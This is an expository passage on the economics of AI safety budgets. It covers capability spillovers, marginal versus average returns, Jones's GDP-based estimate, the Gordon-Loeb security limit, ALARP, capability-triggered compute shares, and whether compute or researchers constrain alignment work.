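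*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) derives a critical level of this leakage for a proposed safety fund. The level is higher when deployment is further off and lower when more safety work remains. The fund would pay only for projects whose measured leakage is below this level by some margin. It would measure leakage by the funded work's correlation with general capability. That correlation is weak evidence of causation, since bigger models may improve on both at once.

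One dispute about leakage is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method for alignment purposes, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it mattered little commercially because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. A commenter replied that ChatGPT had done as much for capability as roughly $10 billion of investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. They disagree partly because the commenter counts the product's total effect, while Christiano counts only what RLHF added over the next-best technique. Only Christiano's measure is marginal, though his estimate could still be wrong.

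The same disagreement came up again in 2026 in *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a post about training models to be better at philosophical and conceptual reasoning so that they can help with alignment. The post warns that these skills would also speed up general AI research. One critic doubts that the skills transfer much, and adds that companies already work so hard on general research ability that a few alignment researchers would have little effect on it. The second objection relies on diminishing returns, since a small spillover adds less to capability research the more heavily labs fund it.

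Evidence is mixed on how much progress in AI capabilities helps safety research. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* used a language model to score 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. Only 2.7 percent needed a frontier model for their central result. Stronger models materially helped another 32.9 percent, and the remaining 64.4 percent used weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3 percent needed a frontier model and 47.9 percent benefited from stronger models. None of the theoretical papers depended on stronger models, while most of the work on evaluations at least benefited from them.

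So *j* is probably near zero for theory and larger for evaluations. But the scores cover only published work, so they omit projects still waiting for a stronger model. They also don't measure what one more chip used for capability research would add when safety researchers already have capable models to study.

Faster capability progress can also reduce safety research by leaving less time for it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation before the next replaces it, so they make less safety progress before each new level of capability. *j* could be negative for a capability chip that mainly speeds up the schedule.

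### Estimating the return on the next chip

In Gan's model, a lab that applied the rule by dividing each team's results by its compute would overstate what the next safety chip achieves. If safety learning per month at a 5 percent share is 1 unit, the average is 0.2 units per percentage point of compute. But half of that learning doesn't depend on safety compute, and the other half grows with the square root of it, so one more point adds only about 0.05 units. Doubling the share to 10 percent raises learning by about a fifth. The average is four times the marginal return for safety research but only twice for capability research, so comparing averages would favor safety research too much. With different assumptions, the bias could run the other way.

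Rejected compute requests would be more informative. The lab could ask reviewers to score every safety and capability proposal on a common scale of expected benefit per chip-hour. If the best rejected safety projects scored higher than the weakest accepted capability projects, the lab should move compute to safety. Teams would have a reason to exaggerate the benefits of their projects, so the lab would need to check past predictions against results. This method would also miss projects that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal, and those might be the largest ones.

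To avoid relying on predictions, the lab could enlarge some project budgets at random and compare the results with those of similar projects. Suppose output grows with the square root of compute, and the spread in output between projects is as large as the average. A 50 percent budget increase would then raise output by about 22 percent, and detecting that reliably would take roughly 310 projects in each group. Quadrupling the budgets would double output, which would take only about 16 projects per group to detect if the spread stayed the same. But the average return over a fourfold increase would be lower than the return on the next chip. The experiment also wouldn't measure the benefits of giving a whole field more compute, and a project short of people might gain little from extra chips.

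Both methods need a measure of output. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of how economists estimate research returns, lists patents and productivity as common measures and describes many difficulties in choosing them. Patents would be a poor measure of safety. One method the survey covers divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of inputs. If safety compute grew fourfold while useful results doubled, the elasticity would be one half. But better models or more experienced staff could have produced some of the growth in results.

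Gan would measure safety knowledge by how much it lowers the logarithm of the hazard. A lab could approximate this by asking independent experts to estimate the hazard before and after seeing a set of results. Their absolute estimates might differ widely even if they agreed that a new test had cut the hazard by a tenth, but β requires only the relative change.

Labs' existing choices offer some indirect evidence. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply and that its strategy prioritizes frontier research. Gan infers that the company values its last unit of research compute above the revenue that unit could earn from customers. This gives a rough lower bound in dollars for what the company thinks research is worth, but not for what the research is worth to the public. It also doesn't separate safety research from capability research,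 because Anthropic says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

If a lab or regulator can measure only one thing, the most useful may be spillovers, meaning whether safety work also advances capability. Gan considers 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works and asks how much a regulator could lose by fixing the shares before knowing which set is true. In the main comparison, the probability of catastrophe could be up to 5.9 percentage points higher than with an informed choice. Knowing about spillovers in advance would eliminate that loss, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. The comparison covers only constant shares and assumes that the regulator can identify spillovers perfectly and for free.

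## Setting the share by the size of the risk

To equalize marginal returns, a lab has to know what additional chips for safety work would achieve. Many arguments for a larger safety share start instead from the size of the danger, which can look easier to judge. On this view, a lab should spend more to prevent a catastrophe that is more likely or more severe.

This principle has two versions, which people often confuse. One makes spending proportional to expected harm, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss. The other makes it proportional to the part of that harm that spending can prevent. Suppose a lab faces two dangers that would do equal damage. There is a 10 percent chance that a deceptive model causes a catastrophe, and research could reduce that chance by 1 percentage point. There is a 2 percent chance that thieves steal a model and cause a catastrophe with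 it, and better security could reduce that chance by 1.5 points. The first version gives deception five times the budget of theft, while the second gives theft one and a half times the budget of deception.

Setting the share by preventable harm comes closer to equalizing marginal returns, but it is still based on what a whole program could achieve rather than what the next dollar would add.

Preventable harm can also grow more slowly than the risk. In Gan's model, shifting compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in another. The starting risk is three times as high in the first scenario, but the shift reduces it by only about twice as much, 24 percentage points compared with 11. The shift cuts the cumulative hazard by a little under half in both scenarios, and a cut of that size lowers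 a high probability by a smaller fraction than a low one.

### Jones's estimate for a whole economy

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is the best-known attempt to calculate a budget from the size of AI risk. It concerns a country's spending, not a lab's, and counts only the risk that everyone dies.

Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. The figure is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Because the $100,000 buys protection for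 the rest of a person's life, it makes sense to spread the payment over time. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate, before allowing for how well the spending works.

Covid-19 is a check on whether such sums are realistic. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones warns that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount. Assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent, an earlier paper by Jones and two co-authors found that society would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. The comparison shows that people accept large costs to avoid small risks of death, but not that money would reduce AI risk as reliably as staying at home reduced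 infections.

The model adds that missing factor. A representative person divides income between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. Safety spending lowers the probability of extinction, δ, and the person keeps the value of future life only if extinction does not happen. At the best split, the last dollar brings as much benefit through survival as it would through consumption. Jones rearranges this condition to:

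s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year, V is about 180. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious value for η and 1 percent a reasonable benchmark for the risk. Multiplying the three numbers (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

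If η is zero, the right budget is zero however large the risk, so the condition supports spending on preventable harm rather than on expected harm. But η also changes with the budget. The full model therefore specifies how risk falls as spending rises. In its baseline, spending can remove only half of a 1 percent risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and the country has ten years before the danger arrives. The published optimum is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

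| Assumption changed from the baseline | Published best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count too | 29.5% |

The last case gives weight to as many future people as are alive today. All the others are selfish, meaning that people care only about their own lives. A risk four times as high, 2 percent instead of 0.5, justifies only 2.8 times the spending. As in the previous section's catastrophe example, more effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget.

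Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk between zero and 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP in the "selfish" simulations, which gave no weight to future generations, and 18.4 percent in the simulations that gave them weight. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the selfish average was 20.7 percent. In a third of the selfish simulations with the lower risk range, however, the best share was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

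These percentages look too high by the paper's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life remaining after those ten years at about 120 years of consumption, with discounting, so the reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. The equations in the March 2025 version appear to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption in the cost.

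If the cost covers all ten years and the other baseline assumptions stay the same, the selfish optimum is to spend nothing on any risk below about 2.4 percent. The published shares then apply to risks ten times as high: 8.3 percent of GDP for a 5 percent risk, 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk and 23.2 percent for a 20 percent risk. The rough estimate of 1.8 percent becomes 0.18 percent a year. If future people are also given weight, even a 1 percent risk would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year.

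So very large spending is justified only if the risk is higher than Jones's baseline or if future generations are given some weight. Neither assumption is extreme. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

### From a share of GDP to a lab's budget

"5 percent of GDP" is a share of the whole economy, so it doesn't imply that a lab should spend 5 percent of its own budget on safety. For the invented lab, which spends $18.5 billion a year, 5 percent of the budget would be $925 million, or $200 million more than it spends on safety now. That is about 0.003 percent of US GDP.

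Converting the dollars instead of the percentage gives an equally odd result. At $85,000 per person and about 340 million people, US GDP is roughly $29 trillion, and 5 percent of that is about $1.4 trillion a year. Even if the frontier labs together spent $200 billion a year, all of it on safety, that would be only 0.7 percent of GDP.

The two shares measure different things. A country can reduce AI risk in many places outside the labs, for example by testing models, securing power grids or preparing to make vaccines quickly. It would pay for this by consuming less. Jones takes AI development as given, so in the model none of the money is taken from building stronger AI. A lab that moves money from capability research to safety research may lower the risk both through the safety research and by slowing the work that creates the danger.

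A lab or regulator could use Jones's valuation of life to calculate how much safety spending must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion to them. Doubling the invented lab's $725 million safety budget for a year would be worthwhile for the American public if it lowered that probability by at least one in 4.7 million.

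It is hard to know whether the money would reduce the risk enough. If it worked only as well as in Jones's baseline, the reduction would be about one in 11.5 million, which is too small. But that baseline describes an economy spending trillions, where the hundredth billion does almost as much good as the first. A lab's best unfunded safety projects could easily do several times better. Because most of the benefit would go to people outside the lab, Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

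### The 37 percent limit in security spending

A company deciding how much to spend on computer security faces a smaller version of the same problem. Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* introduced what became the standard model. In it, a firm makes one investment, *z*, to protect one set of information. With no investment, an attack succeeds with probability *v*, the vulnerability. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, so the expected loss is vL. Spending lowers the vulnerability, though never to zero, and each added dollar helps less than the one before.

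The firm should invest until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. For two broad classes of breach function (the formula linking spending to vulnerability), Gordon and Loeb proved that the best investment is at most 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss.

The limit is easiest to derive when each dollar removes the same fraction *k* of whatever risk remains. The remaining expected loss is then vL × e^(−kz), and the marginal condition is:

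k × vL × e^(−kz) = 1, so z/(vL) = kz × e^(−kz)

The right side is largest when kz equals 1, where it is 1/e. If security works less well than this, the firm stops spending sooner because the money achieves little, and if it works better, the firm needs to spend less.

One of the two classes of function also shows why the most exposed target may not deserve the most money. Suppose L is $10 million and spending *z* million dollars lowers the vulnerability from *v* to v^(1+z):

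| Vulnerability | Expected loss | Best investment | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $0.36 million | 36% |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.79 million | 36% |
| 80% | $8 million | $2.60 million | 32% |
| 90% | $9 million | $0 | 0% |

At 90 percent vulnerability, spending the first $1 million lowers the chance of a breach only to 81 percent, which saves $0.9 million, so the firm does better to keep the money. At 80 percent vulnerability, the same spending saves $1.6 million.

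The 37 percent limit holds more widely than the original proof showed. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended it to a large array of breach functions. It holds as long as no dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. But for some functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions, the optimal investment is as much as half of the expected loss, and relaxing those assumptions slightly can raise the figure to nearly 100 percent. For example, a firm that expects to lose $10 million should spend $9 million on a complete rebuild if that would eliminate the risk and anything less would do nothing. Alignment could resemble this if partial solutions fail against very capable models.

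Maryland Smith Research (2026), the research news service of the business school where Gordon and Loeb work, still presents 37 percent as a practical benchmark for executives. The figure is a maximum, and it is a percentage of the expected loss rather than of the firm's budget. Suppose investors value the invented lab at $500 billion, and it has a 10 percent chance of losing all of that in a catastrophe. Its expected loss is $50 billion, so the limit is about $18.4 billion, almost exactly the lab's total annual spending. Including harm to the public would make the limit far higher. The 37 percent rule therefore excludes almost no alignment budget that a frontier lab could choose.

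### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law assesses each safety measure separately. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and regulators describe the goal as a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

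This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which rejects any measure whose cost exceeds its benefit. Suppose a chemical plant with 25 years left to run has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people. The expected number of deaths over that period is 0.005. If each life counts as £2 million, preventing the explosion is worth £10,000. A new valve that removes the risk for £40,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the regulator regards costs as grossly disproportionate only when they exceed ten times the benefit, the owner has to buy the valve, though they could refuse one that cost £150,000.

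The law sets no fixed multiple. British nuclear regulators have suggested factors from about two for low risks to the public up to ten for high ones, so the required effort rises faster than the risk. Following the rule can be expensive. *TEA Project 4 Vol 1 Assessment of UK Regulatory Regime for SMRs*, a study of whether British regulation suits small modular reactors, found that British requirements for protection systems could force significant and costly design changes. It recommended that reactor vendors facing such demands use cost-benefit analysis to show whether the reduction in risk justifies the expense.

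A lab following ALARP would list the available safety measures, such as another monitoring system, a repeat of an experiment on the largest model or a month of extra testing. It would carry out each one unless it could show that the money and time required were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Its safety share would be the total used by these measures, not a percentage chosen in advance. Requiring gross disproportion can raise that share a lot. In the previous section's example with a 25 percent risk, tripling the weight given to the benefits of safety raises the best share from 14.5 to about 27 percent.

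The rule works best for measures with known effects. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails, but nobody can estimate as confidently how much an interpretability project, which studies a model's internal workings, lowers the chance of catastrophe. The law puts the burden of proof on the employer, so an honest lab that couldn't estimate the benefit would find it hard to refuse any promising project, though a less honest lab could submit a very low estimate.

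### Shares that rise with capability

Some proposals tie the safety share to what models can do instead of estimating the risk directly. Labs already use capability thresholds for other purposes. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes company policies that require stronger security or other safeguards if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. Under a capability-triggered share, reaching such a threshold would require the lab to spend a larger share of its budget on safety.

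*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes such a rule. Labs would commit to using 25 percent of their compute for safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more as the score rises further. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score.

ptd derives the 205 by comparing the damage from two disasters, putting the Chernobyl nuclear accident at $700 billion and the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the most costly AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also puts the Binance loss in the billions. The strongest public model at the time scored 169, and ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. Getting from $4.5 billion, the middle of the Binance range, to $700 billion takes about 7.3 doublings, or 36 points,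 and 169 plus 36 is 205.

The doubling assumption is weak, and ptd calls it heavily simplified and inaccurate. It comes from a relationship that used to hold between the index and the length of tasks that AI can complete, but there is no reason for damage to grow at the same rate as task length. If damage grew by 50% with every 5 points, the same method would put the trigger at about 231. If it quadrupled, the trigger would be 187. The starting point is also uncertain, because the score of the best public model doesn't show what the attackers used or how much it helped them.

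The 25 percent is the midpoint of a range from another comparison. According to ptd, safety accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of many nuclear plants. The post cites a US government technical record and Hitachi's answer in an appendix from a European partnership on small reactors. The appendix summarizes vendors' answers in a project on supply chains, according to the document list of SNETP, a European nuclear research network. One company's answer to a questionnaire is weak evidence about the cost of nuclear plants in general, so the range is better treated as ptd's reading of the two documents than as an established figure.

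Even an accurate figure would be hard to apply to a lab. A reactor's owner pays the capital cost mostly once, in money, while a lab uses compute continuously. Nuclear safety spending buys things like containment buildings and backup cooling, which resemble a lab's monitoring systems more than its alignment research. Safety spending is also hard to separate from other spending, because regulators' quality requirements lead owners to choose more expensive components even in parts of the plant that are not safety-related. If regulators made reactors too safe or not safe enough, a lab that used the same percentage would repeat their mistake.

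The proposal would also need to define what the 25 percent is a share of. At the invented lab, 25 percent of research compute is 125,000 chips, about four times the present safety allocation. If the 25 percent applied to all compute and customers kept their half of the total, safety would get 250,000 chips, half of all the research chips.

Still, a trigger has practical advantages over a risk estimate. People who disagree about whether models will soon become dangerous can agree on what to do if a model reaches a certain score, and a lab gives up little by promising now to act later. ptd defends the proposal mainly as a politically achievable precedent, and concedes that it requires far less than plans that would limit research compute to under 20 percent. The trigger would also come late, since ptd cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at a score of about 210, only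 5 points higher.

Research takes time to produce results, so a lab that waited until the index reached 205 to start new safety projects would have few results from them by 210. Raising the share gradually would help. A lab could start at 6 percent of research compute at a score of 169, add about half a percentage point for each point on the index, and reach 25 percent at 205. A gradual rule also gives the lab less reason to hold a model's score at 204 by delaying a test or leaving out a benchmark. Whether the increase is gradual or sudden, the rule has to cover models the lab uses internally, or the lab could pass the trigger long before the public score did.

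### When risk is uncertain or very high

All these methods need some judgment of the size of the risk, on which informed people differ by orders of magnitude. With ten years of costs included, Jones's model recommends spending nothing on selfish grounds at a 1 percent risk and 8.3 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk. A critic could fairly say that such a model only turns disagreement about the risk into disagreement about the budget.

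One reply is that a decision-maker can average the estimates. Someone who finds risks of 0.1 percent and 10 percent equally credible should plan for an expected risk of about 5 percent, nearly all of which comes from the higher figure. If the odds are ten to one against the higher figure, the average falls to about 1 percent.

But averaging the risk alone can mislead if the value of safety work depends on which estimate is right. Suppose research could remove half of the risk in the 0.1 percent case but none of it in the 10 percent case, because the problem there is too hard. If the two cases are equally likely, research would prevent 0.025 percentage points of risk on average. Taking half of the 5 percent average would suggest 2.5 points, which is a hundred times too much. The decision-maker has to estimate the preventable harm in each case and then average those estimates.

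Alignment work doesn't necessarily become less tractable as risk rises. A high risk may mean that alignment is very difficult, in which case extra compute could achieve little, like the $1 million spent on the firm with 90 percent vulnerability. But it may also mean that labs are moving fast and have neglected work that would help. Gan's two scenarios are closer to this second case, because the same program removes about the same fraction of the hazard in both and so prevents more harm where the risk is higher. A lab can't tell which explanation is right from the estimated probability of catastrophe alone, so it would also have to look at why the estimate is high.

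If the risk is very high, a larger safety budget may not be enough. British regulators normally treat an industrial risk of death to members of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, whatever the benefits. A 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times that limit. Under the British approach, the operator would have to reduce the risk or stop.

For AI, the usual alternative to a larger budget is pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. Its proposals followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would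 delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should use it to put stronger policies in place.

Gan's results are less favorable to slowing down. Even when the starting risk is 75 percent, taking extra safety compute only from customers leaves a final risk at most one percentage point higher than the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. But the model sets a deadline for every capability milestone and limits how much customers can lose, so it does not test a long pause. The remaining risk, about 51 percent, would be intolerable by any ordinary safety standard.

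Taking chips from capability research to fund a large enough safety share also slows a lab down by itself. If the invented lab raised its safety allocation from 30,000 to 250,000 chips by taking them from capability research, that research would fall from 470,000 chips to 250,000. Under Gan's square-root assumption, it would then run about 27 percent slower.

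## Whether compute, people or ideas limit alignment progress

A larger safety budget helps only to the extent that it buys what is scarce. Raising the invented lab's safety allocation from 30,000 to 250,000 chips would give each of its 200 safety researchers 1,250 chips instead of 150. The extra chips could speed up their work a lot if they have experiments waiting, but most of the chips would do little good if they need more colleagues or don't know which experiments would help.

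### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Economists often use a formula in which it is constant:

Y = [0.5 K^r + 0.5 L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is compute and L is the number of researchers, each measured relative to a starting level. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). Doubling both inputs always doubles output.

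Suppose K and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). Doubling compute raises output by a third, to 1/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1.33. Adding more compute shrinks 0.5/K toward zero but leaves the other term at 0.5, so output can at most double. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, and a shortage of either one limits output.

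Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so doubling compute raises output by about 46 percent, to (0.5 × √2 + 0.5)² = 1.46, and output can keep growing without limit as compute is added. With an elasticity of exactly 1, output is the square root of K × L.

| Compute multiplied by | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
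|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Any amount | Below 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The elasticity makes little difference when compute doubles but a very large difference when it grows a hundredfold. A lab whose compute quadruples every year therefore needs to account for it, while one that plans to increase its safety compute by a fifth can mostly ignore it.

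The elasticity of substitution also determines whether a lab should add more of whichever input it lacks. Suppose a team has only a quarter of the compute in the example (K = 0.25, L = 1). With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling compute raises output by 67 percent, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by only 11 percent. With an elasticity of 2, doubling compute raises output by 30 percent and doubling the number of researchers raises it by 63 percent, because researchers can do much of the work that compute would otherwise do. So a low ratio of chips to researchers doesn't necessarily mean that a team needs more chips.

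### Estimates for AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, a lab that minimizes its costs should then buy far more compute per employee, and the labs did. The 27 yearly observations give an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about sixfold.

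However, raw compute may be the wrong input to count, because a result from a small model may not hold for one a thousand times larger. Researchers may need experiments close in size to the lab's largest training runs. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at frontier scale costs ten times as much. Something like this happened at the labs, and they still spent a rising share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers could not replace large experiments. When Whitfill and Wu count frontier-sized experiments instead of raw compute, they estimate the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would achieve nothing.

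Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of each lab's training compute. The exact fraction doesn't affect the results, but keeping it constant means the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data. They acknowledge that this could make the −0.10 figure badly wrong. Their headcounts also include operations and product staff, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job postings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

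Other industries offer a rough comparison. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites economic estimates that correspond to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87, with one study of US manufacturing at 0.7. With fixed compute and unlimited researchers, research could go at most 2 to 100 times faster, depending on where in this range the elasticity falls.

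Forethought expects compute to constrain AI research less than these figures imply. Most of the estimates cover short periods, in which firms have little time to reorganize, and many come from data where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Over the past decade, the largest runs grew faster than the world's total supply of compute, so fewer frontier-sized experiments were possible, yet Forethought sees no slowdown in algorithmic progress. It settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement.

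Some people who run the experiments are more worried about compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five researchers at leading AI companies were asked to imagine 900 times as much research labor with no more compute. A main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, an assumption chosen mainly because it is plausible and simplifies the model.

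Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate how much each input contributes, using what labs spend on it. If a lab minimizes its costs, adding 1 percent more of an input raises research effort by 1 percent times that input's share of research spending. The invented lab spends $525 million a year on chips for safety and $200 million on safety researchers, so 1 percent more chips would raise safety research effort by about 0.72 percent and 1 percent more researchers would raise it by about 0.28 percent. This works only if the lab can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. If it would pay $1 million a year for another good alignment researcher but can't find one, the spending share understates what that researcher would add.

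### Whether the estimates apply to alignment

All of these estimates concern capability research, where labs can measure progress by how much less compute they need to reach a given level of ability. Alignment research has no agreed measure of progress, and some topics require large experiments more than others.

Even in capability research, only some discoveries depend on scale. Epoch AI's example of one that doesn't is layer normalization, a technique for making training more stable and efficient, which sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common today. Alignment findings probably vary in a similar way. Researchers can use a small model to develop a tool for locating facts inside models, then try it on a larger one. But they can't study skilled deception in a model too weak to deceive its testers. Whitfill and Wu's higher elasticity estimate seems a better guide to the first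 kind of work, and their lower one to the second, so a single elasticity for all alignment research would hide this difference.

### The evidence that compute is scarce

Theoretical research needs very little compute. Interpretability research needs compute to run the model and to train the tools that analyze its internal activity, so it needs more as models get larger. Oversight research, which looks for ways that people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones, often involves training the same model many times under different kinds of supervision. If one training run takes 500 chips for a week, comparing four methods with five runs of each takes 10,000 chips for a week, which is a third of the invented lab's safety allocation.

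Labs ration compute. OpenAI's former Superalignment team got far less than the 20% of secured compute that the company had promised it, according to Fortune (2024). But capability researchers also have to wait. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) describes a queue for chips at Google, even though the company makes its own. So when a lab refuses a safety team's request, that shows compute is scarce there, but the team might not have used it better than the people who got it.

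The shortage of compute is easier to see outside the labs. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page says many researchers outside industry can't pursue advanced safety research because large models are expensive and cumbersome to run. The center offers a free cluster of 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The cluster is equivalent to about 25 H100s, a sixth of what one safety researcher has at the invented lab. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models anyone can download. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about three chips for a year.

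Asking researchers whether they need more compute can underestimate the need. Researchers who surveyed academics about compute told AIhub, a website about AI research, that people with little compute were less concerned than policymakers expected because they had already chosen projects that didn't need much. The earlier count of safety papers that needed a frontier model may be too low for the same reason.

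### The evidence that people are scarce

Alignment is still a small field. By a rough count, 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 worked on governance and other non-technical questions. The technical group grew about 26 percent a year, while the largest labs' compute grew roughly fourfold a year.

If safety compute grows as fast as the labs' total compute, people can quickly become the scarce input. If K and L again start at 1, and compute quadruples each year for three years while the number of researchers doubles over the whole period, K reaches 64 and L reaches 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 3.9, just below 4, the most that two units of researchers allow. Doubling compute again would add less than 2 percent, but doubling the researchers would add 94 percent. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to 22, and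 doubling compute again would add 83 percent, compared with 13 percent for doubling the researchers. Under the lower elasticity, the extra compute that safety gets from a constant share of a fast-growing budget soon adds little unless hiring speeds up.

Some employers and funders already describe a shortage of people. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, considers talent a bigger bottleneck than money, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider interview. METR had 35 staff and wanted to be many times larger. It offered salaries of up to $503,000, and Barnes said it could raise the money it needed. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned in *A Call for AI Safety Research* to spend about $40 million over five months in 2025, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. This suggests that it expected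 good proposals to run out before money did.

AI safety may get much more money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that a further $40 billion a year depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. If all of that $40 billion went to AI safety, it would come to about $36 million a year for each of the 1,100 people in the field in 2025, roughly the size of Redwood's grant. Their salaries could use only a small part of it, so most would have to pay for compute or for bringing in many new people.

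The main shortage seems to be of experienced researchers. In late 2026, Anthropic opened a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. It requires no background in machine learning, pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and includes a compute budget. According to the announcement, the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters most in AI research.

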